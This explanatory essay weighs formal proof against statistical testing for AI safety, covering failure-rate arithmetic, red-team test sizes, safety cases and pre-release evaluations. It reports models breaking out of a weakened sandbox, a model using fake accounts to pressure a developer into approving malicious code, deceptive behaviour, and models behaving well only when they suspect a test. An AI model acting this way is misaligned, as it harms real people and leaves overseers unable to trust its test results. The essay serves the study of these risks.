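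In November 2025 ARIA called off its selection of a team to develop the machine learning for this system. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so he thought the abilities the team was supposed to develop would soon arrive anyway. ARIA moved £18 million from this work to tools for writing and checking proofs. It later dropped the second phase of its work on physical systems and made cybersecurity the main application. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. This weakens the original plan, because a gatekeeper can't control a model that anyone can run without one.

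Dalrymple has since become an adviser to the programme, and Nora Ammann has replaced him as director. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by having large numbers of AI agents produce verified software. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect connections between power grids, water systems and other infrastructure.

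ARIA gave other reasons for the changes, so they don't show that proofs about physical systems are impossible. But the programme will now produce less evidence on whether world models work outside computers, which Dickson doubts. Its purpose has also moved away from claim (c). It originally planned to restrict how people deploy AI, but now aims to protect other systems in a world where unverified AI is already available.

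### Proving the parts around a model

Both sides accept that proof is useful for parts of a system with exact specifications. A developer can try to prove that nobody gets into a computer without valid credentials, that a secret key never leaves a chip, or that a processor stops after 30 days unless it receives signed permission to continue. These proofs don't depend on the AI's internal workings. Ammann cites an American military research programme in which testers made sustained attacks on real systems, such as a crewed helicopter, and the verified components, including seL4, withstood them. Idaho National Laboratory's *Grounded Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence for National Security (GRAINS) Workshop Breakout Questions* (2026) also treats formal methods as a possible way to guarantee boundaries around unpredictable AI.

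Access rules don't control what people do once they have been admitted. A proof that a laboratory's computer admits only authorised staff doesn't stop a chatbot from persuading one of them to run a dangerous experiment. Proving that an AI can't harm other people's computers is also much harder than proving that one computer can resist it, because the proof would have to account for the weaknesses of all those other computers.

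Designers can add a monitor and a simple backup controller to an AI that controls equipment. Suppose a neural network flies a drone towards a fence at a steady 20 metres per second, and the backup can slow the drone by 5 metres per second every second, so the drone needs 40 metres to stop. If the monitor checks once a second, it has to hand over control when the drone is 60 metres from the fence, because the drone covers another 20 metres before the next check. The proof covers the monitor, the backup and the equations of motion, but not the network. It also assumes limits on conditions such as wind, so the guarantee does not hold in a storm that exceeds them.

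Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry extend this idea to systems that depend on a network's outputs. They define verified AI as AI with strong, "ideally provable", assurances that it meets mathematical requirements, which allows evidence short of proof. They offer fifteen principles for describing the environment, writing specifications, modelling systems that learn, making verification faster, and designing systems that are correct from the start.

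One of these principles avoids the need to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, which nobody can do. Designers specify how the whole car must behave, for example that it keeps a minimum distance from every object, and then work out which of the network's errors could break that rule. Mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist may not matter if the car brakes for both, but failing to detect a nearby object does. Another is to calculate which assumptions about the environment the car's safety depends on, and to have the car check them as it drives. If fog makes one of them false, the car can slow down or hand control to the driver.

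### What would settle the disagreement

Dickson's objections make claim (c) more burdensome, but a person can accept all of them and still hold it. If nobody can prove that a powerful general AI is safe, (c) implies that nobody should deploy one. Tegmark and Omohundro are prepared for a high price, and ask whether human survival is worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion. Dalrymple and colleagues would require strong guarantees only above some level of risk, which limits the burden. To refute (c), critics would have to show that some other kind of evidence is good enough when attackers may be better than the testers, or that the benefits of deployment justify the remaining risk.

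Advocates of proof would have to show that the method works for harms that occur outside a computer. They could publish a limit on how often an AI controlling a power grid will cause a blackout, let independent engineers look for errors in the world model, and then count the blackouts over several years. They would also need to show that systems built this way can do most of the work people want from AI, and that governments could enforce the rule even though people can already run unverified models on their own hardware.

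## How much a record of passed tests can show

Testers can count blackouts, crashes or harmful answers without a complete specification or a model of the world, as long as they can recognise a failure when one happens. But the number of trials they need rises as the acceptable failure rate falls.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of the cases it meets in use, and a tester draws n cases independently at random. Each trial succeeds with probability 1 − p, so all n succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. After a clean record, the tester wants to know how large p could still be. By convention, testers rule out any p that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. The limit is therefore the value at which

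(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in n independent runs can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 1,000 runs without a failure, that limit is about 0.3%. To claim that the rate is below one in a billion, the tester needs about three billion runs with no failures, or about 4.7 billion with one failure.

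A system that only just meets the limit will nearly always fail this test. If its true failure rate is one in a billion, three billion runs produce three failures on average, and the chance of seeing none is only 5%. To have a 90% chance of passing, a system must fail about 28 times less often than the limit allows.

### Aircraft software

Aviation rules limit catastrophic failures in civil airliners to one per billion hours of operation. The rules exempted software from this limit, but Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a limit derived from risk analysis should cover every cause of failure. They don't consider the limit excessive. Across a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a single system that just meets it has about a 10% chance of causing at least one catastrophic failure, and each aircraft has many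 such systems.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test software with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such software runs for an average of ten billion hours, or more than a million years, before it fails. With 10,000 copies running day and night, testers would wait 114 years on average for the first failure. A test with reasonable error rates would have to continue until the third failure, which would take about 342 years.

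Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by asking what an observer should believe. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give even odds that it will run for another 1,000 without failing. By the same reasoning, the observer would have to see a billion hours without failure before giving even odds on another billion.

Fixing bugs during the test doesn't shorten it much, because the bugs that cause frequent failures show up first and those that rarely cause failures remain. In one military-style command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. In data from some other large systems, about a third of the bugs each caused an error only once in 5,000 years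 of running. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from a program after testers had removed its first six bugs. They estimated that it would reach the required reliability after 23 bugs had been removed, and that finding the 23rd would take 340,000 years.

They found one exception, for systems that receive inputs much less often in use than in testing. If a system receives one input a day in use and testers can run ten a second, a test for the same reliability takes about 16 months. Language models can also be tested quickly because developers can run many copies at once, but a person or a program has to judge the outputs. If an automatic judge misses half of all failures, the tester needs twice as many clean runs to show the same reliability. If it always misses one kind of failure, no number of runs will reveal that kind.

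Certification bodies have avoided the problem by relying on good engineering practice instead of a measured failure rate. Good practice may justify some confidence that a program has no serious faults, a rationale that Littlewood and Strigini (2014) discuss in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*. Suppose an engineer is 90% confident of this before testing, and the program then completes 10,000 flights without failing. Even on the worst assumption about how often a faulty version would fail, the chance that it completes another 10,000 without failing is about 97%, compared with 50% for an observer with no prior opinion. This reasoning can't help with language models, because nobody believes they have no faults.

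Another solution is to rely less on the software. Under British nuclear guidelines from the early 1990s, designers could not assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Other safeguards had to supply the rest of the protection. Testers can check a claimed failure rate of one in 10,000 with 30,000 failure-free trials.

### Driverless cars

For driverless cars, the natural limit to set on the failure rate is the rate for human drivers. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than this. The rule of three gives the same figure, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million. A hundred cars driving day and night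 at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Google's test cars had by then driven 1.3 million miles without a death. By the same rule, this showed only that their death rate was below about 230 per 100 million miles, a limit roughly 200 times the human rate.

Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes much longer. Kalra and Paddock estimate that if the cars' true death rate is 20% lower, they would have to drive 11 billion miles to give a good chance of detecting the difference, which would take the same hundred cars about 500 years. Over that distance, the expected number of deaths is about 124 with human drivers and 99 with driverless cars. Chance can easily move such a count by ten in either direction, so over a much shorter distance it could hide the difference. Testing for more common events takes less driving. Showing that the cars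 do no worse than people on reported injuries takes only 3.9 million miles, if none occur.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't demonstrate safety before release. They recommended pilot programmes and regulations that change as evidence arrives. Waymo has since built up most of its record by carrying passengers, which means much of the evidence about its cars came after deployment.

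### What a clean red-team test can certify

In red-teaming, testers try to provoke an AI model into harmful output. Kaur (2026) applies similar arithmetic to these tests in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. AdvBench, a widely used test set, has 520 prompts. If a model responds harmfully to one such prompt in 1,000, the chance that it responds harmlessly to all 520 is 0.999^520, or 59%. Testers need about 3,000 prompts to bring this chance below 5%, but the largest of the eight test sets Kaur examined has 2,100. If the rate is one in 100, 299 prompts are enough.

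The 59% is the chance that a model with this harm rate passes. It isn't the chance that a model which passed has this harm rate, which also depends on what the tester believed beforehand. Kaur handles this by comparing two hypotheses, that the harm rate is p and that it is only half of p. A clean test multiplies the odds of the higher rate by

[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ.

If p is one in 1,000 and there are 520 prompts, this is 0.77. A tester who initially thought the two rates equally likely would still give the higher one a probability of 44%. If p is one in 100, the tester would give the higher rate a probability of 7% after the same test.

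The table gives the number of clean prompts needed to meet several standards.

| Harm rate | Chance of a clean result below 5% | Odds of the higher rate halved | Odds cut tenfold | Odds cut a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

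Kaur derives the standard from how bad each kind of mistake would be. A regulator who starts from even odds that a model is safe, and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, should require the hundredfold cut.

If a developer can run only a fixed number of test prompts, even a perfect result falls short of the standard for harms rarer than a certain rate. With 100,000 prompts and the weakest standard in the table, halving the odds, that threshold is about one in 72,000. For rarer harms, Kaur recommends that developers stop enlarging the test set and look for other evidence. The threshold depends on the number of prompts and the standard. A developer may not know whether a particular harm falls below it, because nobody has good measurements of how often models help with, say, biological weapons.

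Developers can learn more from a test that tends to give different results for safe and unsafe models. Suppose a team of experts spends a week trying to get dangerous instructions out of a model, and this works on 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the team fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine, because failure has a 10% chance with an unsafe model and a 90% chance with a safe one. One failed campaign provides about as much evidence as 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of one in 1,000, and two independent failed campaigns reduce the odds by a factor of 81.

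A high success rate with unsafe models doesn't by itself make the team's failure strong evidence that a model is safe. If the team succeeded with 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, five failed campaigns would provide less evidence than one failed campaign by the team in the first example. If it succeeded equally often with both, its failure would provide no evidence.

These percentages are illustrations, and real ones are hard to get. To measure the success rate on unsafe models, developers need a model known to have the dangerous ability, and Kaur finds that they almost never report such a measurement. The rate also overstates the evidence if the model under test recognises the test and hides its ability. A campaign of 100 prompts counts as only one trial, because the experts choose each prompt based on the last answer.

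### Using proof to reduce the number of trials

Proof can make a very low failure rate testable by reducing the number of cases that need testing. Suppose a proof shows that a system never fails except possibly on a fraction w of the cases it meets. If it fails on a fraction q of those, its overall failure rate is w · q. To keep this below a target τ, the tester has to show that q is below τ/w. By the rule of three, this takes

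3 ÷ (τ/w) = 3w/τ

clean runs. If w is one in a million and τ is one in a billion, about 3,000 runs are enough, instead of three billion. The tester must draw them from the unproved cases. In a random sample of all cases, only one in a million would be useful, and the total would be three billion again.

Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, built a tool that divides the work in this way. In one example, a safety monitor mostly receives small numbers and can fail only on inputs of 50 or more. An automatic solver proves that all smaller inputs are safe, which covers 99.43% of use. The solver can't determine whether the rest are safe, so the tool samples only those, and each run there is about 176 times as informative as one on an ordinary input. On programs with rare failures concentrated in a few regions, the tool needed up to 100 times fewer runs than plain sampling.

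Engineers could use the same method for the verified drone monitor, whose proof assumes a limit on wind speed, by testing it only in winds above that limit. They would need to know how often such winds occur. If the winds are 1,000 times as common as the engineers assumed, the failure rate they can claim is also 1,000 times as high. A hardware flaw like Meltdown could also cause failures in cases the proof supposedly covers.

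For a language model as a whole, w is close to 1, because nobody can specify good behaviour for most prompts. The method works better for a system that sends its most dangerous actions through a verified gatekeeper and leaves only a small, known share of them to the model.

### Related trials and changing conditions

The rule of three assumes independent trials, but test writers often produce many versions of the same idea. If 520 prompts come in families of 25 rewordings, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.1, a standard correction divides the count by 1 + 24 × 0.1, or 3.4. The 520 prompts then provide only about as much evidence as 153 independent ones.

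Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, studied detectors that find cars in laser scans of a road. Scans from the same drive resemble each other, so they counted each drive as one trial. Neither of two well-known datasets had enough drives to show that the share of false detections stayed within any of the researchers' target limits.

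Different systems can also fail together. If three programs each fail on one input in 1,000, and fail independently, all three will fail on only one input in a billion. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson that tested whether failures are independent, using 27 separately written versions of a program and a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict, partly because some inputs are hard for every programmer to handle correctly. The same may be true of AI models that check each other's work, especially if they learned from similar data.

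The tests must also match the operating conditions, as Wiesbrock's cats-and-dogs example showed. A tester can allow for a limited mismatch. If no kind of case is more than ten times as common in use as in the tests, the failure rate in use is at most ten times the rate in the tests, and the rule of three's upper limit rises from 3/n to 30/n. Without some such limit on the mismatch, a clean record places no limit on the failure rate in use, because every failure could come from cases the tests left out. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) warns that a long run of successes may only mean that the inputs were easy, or that the program generating them never produces the ones that cause failures. More tests from the same source can't rule out either possibility.

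Kaur compared the prompts in two test sets, one of them AdvBench, with 9,089 real questions that users had asked chatbots. The test prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real questions. Most of those questions came from ordinary users, so the difference doesn't make the prompts bad tests of misuse, but there is no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with. Even when a test matches real use, conditions can change later. When Patel and Jung counted individual scans, a setting that kept false detections within the limit in clear weather could let them exceed it in rain.

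### Losing the record with each update

A record of passed tests is evidence about the system that passed them. Retraining a model produces a different system, and the old record is evidence about the new one only as far as developers can show that the two behave alike.

Littlewood and Strigini point out that an ordinary bug fix may introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse the new fault could be. The only remedy they see is to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure caused by the fix. Programmers can at least read the lines they changed. Retraining a neural network changes numbers that it uses for many different inputs, so correcting one answer may alter others that nobody thinks to check.

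After a failure is fixed, keeping it in the record and assuming that the fix changed nothing can be more cautious than restarting the count of clean runs. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites this 1997 result by Bev Littlewood and David Wright. If the target is one failure in 1,000 and the program fails on run 100, restarting requires 3,000 clean runs, while keeping the failure requires more than 4,600. If the failure comes late, restarting is more cautious because it discards the many successes that came before. Neither calculation accounts for the possibility that the fix made the program worse.

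With a self-improving system, this problem never goes away, because each new version starts without a record. The more often the system updates, the shorter each version's record is. Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases a day and replaces itself every night. If it makes no errors, the day's record shows that the current version's failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. After ten years without an error, the system has handled 36.5 million cases, which would support a limit of about one in 12 million if it had never changed, but the current version still has only one day's record.

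Ordinary gains in performance are much easier to measure than rare failures. A tester needs only about 360 tasks for each version to detect a rise in the success rate from 60% to 70%. A system can therefore keep improving measurably even though testers have to start collecting evidence about its rare failures again after every update. This is a reason to doubt claim (b), that continued improvement requires verification, if verification includes ruling out rare failures. It also supports claim (c), the rule against unverified systems, in cases where a rare failure would be a disaster.

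Developers could still rely on the old record if they could limit what each update changes. If an update alters the system's behaviour on at most a fraction d of cases, the new failure rate is at most the old one plus d. After 100 such updates, it is at most the original rate plus 100d. To keep the total increase below one in a million, developers would have to ensure that each update alters fewer than one case in 100 million.

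Testing is a poor way to show that d is this small. If the old and new versions give the same output on n random cases, the rule of three shows only that d is below 3/n, which takes as many runs as testing the new version from scratch. The comparison is easier to automate, because a computer can check whether two outputs match and people need to judge only those that differ. But a large improvement in ability should change many outputs, so d will usually be far too big.

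The limit therefore has to come from proof or from the system's design. If engineers can prove that an update affects only one case in a million, they can test those cases alone, and 3,000 clean runs show that the update adds less than one failure per billion cases. Scrivens's verifier also limits the effect of each update, though only for narrow properties. Engineers can also keep a safeguard fixed while the model behind it changes. A proof about the safeguard stays valid if it covers every output the model could produce, but the safeguard's test record may not, because the new model may produce outputs that were rare before.

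Developers could also rely on the record of the updating process. If they start with no opinion about how often it succeeds, and its first n updates all turn out well, the probability that the next one will too is (n + 1)/(n + 2), by Littlewood and Strigini's formula. After 100 good updates, the chance that the next is bad is still about 1%, which is too high if a bad update could be catastrophic. The formula also assumes that the process stays the same, but in a self-improving system each update changes the system that will produce the next.

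### Certification by regulators

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that regulators certify AI systems by sampling. A regulator would publish an acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions it covers. The developer would then use a statistical tool to show that the system stays within that rate, and repeat the test after every significant update.

Publishing a maximum failure rate in advance is the best part of the proposal. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to assess high-risk systems but doesn't set a limit on how often one may fail. A stated limit would let outsiders repeat the test and challenge the result without access to a company's model parameters.

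The tool they recommend, RoMA, is less convincing for very low failure rates. It randomly alters an input, such as a picture, many times. For each altered version, it records the network's confidence in the highest-scoring wrong answer. It then fits a bell curve to these scores, transforming them first if necessary, and calculates what share of the curve lies beyond the point of failure. A companion tool, gRoMA, averages the results over many pictures.

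The bell curve lets RoMA estimate a failure rate far below 3/n, but only by assuming that scores follow the curve beyond the range anyone has observed. A probability of one in a billion corresponds to scores about six standard deviations above the average. Suppose a separate flaw makes the network fail on one altered picture in a million. A sample of 1,000 would almost certainly miss it, so the curve would look the same and an estimate of one in a billion would be 1,000 times too low. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic flaw.

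RoMA reportedly came within 1% of the exact answer on small aircraft networks, and within 0.17 percentage points in a test on text. This is good accuracy for a system that succeeds 94% of the time, but an error of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times a limit of one in a billion.

Their main example is an emergency braking system with a limit of one failure in a billion hours. They report no measured failure rate for it. They suggest calculating the sample size with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard formula. For a margin of error of one in a billion and 99% confidence, it requires about 2.3 billion billion pictures, far more than the rule of three would.

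Language models' scores often don't fit a bell curve even after the transformation, and the method then can't issue a certificate. Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the range of conditions until the scores fit. A developer who did this might certify a model for conditions chosen because the scores fit, rather than for the conditions its users meet. The certificate also doesn't cover deliberate attacks, which are the main worry of people who want proof.

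The proposal would work better if it set modest limits and didn't rely on a bell curve. A regulator could require a failure rate below one in 10,000 and, after each update, ask for 30,000 cases without a failure, freshly drawn from realistic conditions. Where a computer can judge the answers, even a system that updates every night could take this test. But a self-improving system may submit many candidates, and some bad ones will pass by luck. If it submits 100 that each fail just over once in 10,000 cases, about five will pass. The regulator would have to ask for about 76,000 cases without a failure per candidate to have less than a 5% chance of passing any of them.

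## Tests of language models before release

AI companies release language models on much looser evidence than a published failure limit and 30,000 cases without a failure. They test what a model can do and how it behaves, let outside evaluators examine it, and write an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Their leaders then decide whether to release it.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three stages in bringing a model to customers. During research, the model stays in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can reach. Next, OpenAI's own staff use the model while the company monitors it closely and tests its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend). Outside customers get it last, with added protection against misuse. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI trains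 its models without an internet connection and can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds.

The second stage matters most for self-improvement because staff use a new model to help build the next one. A company that tested its models only before public release would let an untested model work on its successor. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed an even earlier requirement: structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, may continue.

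### Capability tests

A capability test measures the most a model can do, including things its developer doesn't want it used for. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds. OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks of a model that reaches "High" before deploying it, and a model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development. An internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards to the company's leadership, which can approve or reject them.

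In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

High scores on such tests are convincing evidence that a model has an ability, but low scores are weaker evidence that it lacks one, since different prompts or tools might have improved the result. Testers also run out of hard tasks. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that METR had not seen any public model solve, and METR said it would need more hard tasks to put an upper limit on the model's abilities. It still judged, partly from other evidence, that Mythos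 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

Other tests measure how much a model helps people who already know a field. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos 5.2, which came out in November. In one task, about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overstated how new its ideas were.

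Anthropic decided that these results didn't cross its next biology threshold. Mowshowitz agrees, but wants to know what number would have crossed it. His complaint is fair, because without a limit stated in advance, outsiders can only judge whether the decision seems sensible.

### Alignment tests in simulated work

In an alignment test, testers give a model a task and the tools to do it, then record whether the model breaks the rules along the way. In one such test, Anthropic puts the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counts the scenarios in which the model uses credentials or files from outside the sandbox. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 did this in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

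This test doesn't require a general definition of good behaviour, because it only checks whether the model used something from outside the sandbox. The fall from 39% to 3.1% is too large to be due to chance in any test with a reasonable number of scenarios. But neither figure is an estimate of how often the model would do this in ordinary work, where the rate could be much lower because Anthropic deliberately made the sandbox easy to leave. A test like this is better for comparing models than for predicting how many incidents a company will have.

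Tests of this kind can stop a release. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but shelved it in September. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), quotes OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to the tasks it had permission to do.

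OpenAI gave up a planned release despite the expense, so it evidently takes its tests seriously. The episode is much weaker evidence about how many bad models the tests would miss. As with red-team campaigns, measuring that would require trying the tests on models with known faults.

### When a model suspects a test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models before release for evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In one AISI test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

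Suspicion of being tested can distort results. A hypothetical model follows the rules whenever it classifies a task as a test and breaks them otherwise. If it classifies 96% of test runs as tests, the testers will measure a failure rate of 4%, even though the model would break the rules every time it classified a task as real work. More test runs wouldn't correct this estimate, because they still wouldn't match the operating conditions.

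Nothing suggests that Mythos 5.2 is this extreme. A model can consider that something may be a test without concluding that it is, and neither has to change what the model does. An employee may wonder whether a strange email is a phishing exercise and still handle it as they would a real one. But a sandbox figure of 3.1% can't by itself rule out the extreme case, because it is below 4%.

Testers need to know how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls a model "invariant" if it behaves the same whether or not it believes it is in a test. Anthropic has started to measure this effect. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state reviews each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the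 suspicion appears to have affected a particular choice. Mythos 5.2 scored that high in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

cheema objects that these figures give neither the direction nor the size of the effect. The choice might be a harmless one, such as mentioning in a reply that the situation looks artificial, or it might be a decision not to steal a password. There is a little indirect evidence in the sandbox results. Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 broke out at almost the same rate although Mythos 5.2 scored higher for awareness, which is not what one would expect if awareness alone were keeping the rate down. Two models and two different tests can't settle much, though.

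Suspicion can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, AISI gave Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, as it usually did then, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) recounts that in one case the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

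AISI's researchers then recreated the exercise in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often reasoned, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the simulation. But it also often attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure, even when the model reasoned that its targets were simulated.

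The incident also shows that a model can mistake real life for a test. If a model suspects that every situation is a test, good test results may carry over to real use, because the model will behave well there too. But it may also harm a real person because it thinks they are a character in an exercise.

Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 when Anthropic and AISI investigated. According to XenoSpectrum, the two organisations disagree about whether this is due to better training or to the models' awareness of being evaluated. Evaluators could test this by running the same scenario in several versions, from an obvious exercise to a close copy of real work, and checking whether the failure rate rises as the setting becomes more convincing. This gets harder as models get better at noticing small signs that a scenario is artificial.

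A developer can also watch what a model does in actual use. This avoids unrealistic tests, but the results can still mislead if the model behaves differently when it expects to be watched. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch bad behaviour are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

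### What a safety case argues

Since no single test is enough, developers combine their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The aviation and nuclear power industries have long used safety cases. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI models as in those industries.

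Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, comes close to being one. Its section on misalignment, which mainly concerns Mythos 5 and an unreleased model, rests on eight claims:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal.
2. The expected harm from known misalignment is low.
3. Severe misalignment that affects the model's behaviour generally, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely.
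4. The expected harm from severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts is low.
5. If known or context-dependent misalignment does threaten a catastrophe, safeguards are likely to prevent it.
6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe from the general, unnoticed kind.
7. Anthropic has considered the right threats.
8. The risk that somebody has deliberately built misalignment into a model is low.

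The second claim shows most clearly how a safety case differs from a proof of correctness. Anthropic acknowledges that its models sometimes misbehave, but argues that the expected harm is small, given what the models can do, how people use them and what safeguards surround them. This argument could be correct even for a model that makes mistakes every day. It could also become incorrect without any change to the model, if somebody switched off a safeguard or put the model to a new use.

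The claims support each other, but less than their number suggests. The third, for example, rests on experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, the details of how Anthropic trained these models, and its alignment tests. According to the report, each of these shows only that hidden misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". If each cut the odds of hidden misalignment to a third, and they were independent, together they would cut the odds to 1/81 of the original odds. But if a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, the results of the alignment tests would be misleading, and if earlier models did the same, the experience with them would be misleading too. The combined evidence would then be much weaker. One limitation Anthropic lists in the report is that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

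A premise can also turn out to be false. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an account of the document on the security blog ai.rud.is, notes that Anthropic had discovered an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that screen for help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic went back and made its assessment of that risk less favourable, and it also raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The company deserves credit for these revisions, but for eleven months its safeguards had been weaker than it thought.

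Whether a safety case is enough for claim (c), the rule against unverified systems, depends on what "verified" means. A safety case can't satisfy Tegmark and Omohundro, but it may satisfy someone who asks only for good reasons to think the risk is acceptable, if people outside the company can examine those reasons and point out any flaws.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR has twice reviewed the coverage of automated research in Anthropic's risk reports. The concern is that AI could take over scientific work and speed it up dangerously. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and all less capable Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.6 had already scored near the maximum on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

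METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, concludes that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The most important survey question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the tools around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who put the chance at 40% would have given the same answers as sixteen who put it at 1%, so this question could not show that the risk was very low.

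Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with these five, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one participant had never answered the question directly. METR had no reason to think Anthropic put strong pressure on anyone, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. But following up only with the people who gave worrying answers biases the result in one direction. Some of the other eleven might also have changed their minds if anyone had asked them to explain.

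METR also found a gap in Anthropic's argument that the risk was low because the model couldn't fully automate research. AI systems could run every experiment and analyse every result while people still chose the overall direction. This would fall short of full automation but could still speed up AI progress enormously.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests suggested this, and the public had been using Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a field of science. A reviewer can reject a safety case's argument and still accept its conclusion on other grounds, whereas an invalid step in a proof leaves the theorem unproved. That is useful, but it should worry a company that its conclusion needed support from other evidence, some of which arrived only after the model's release.

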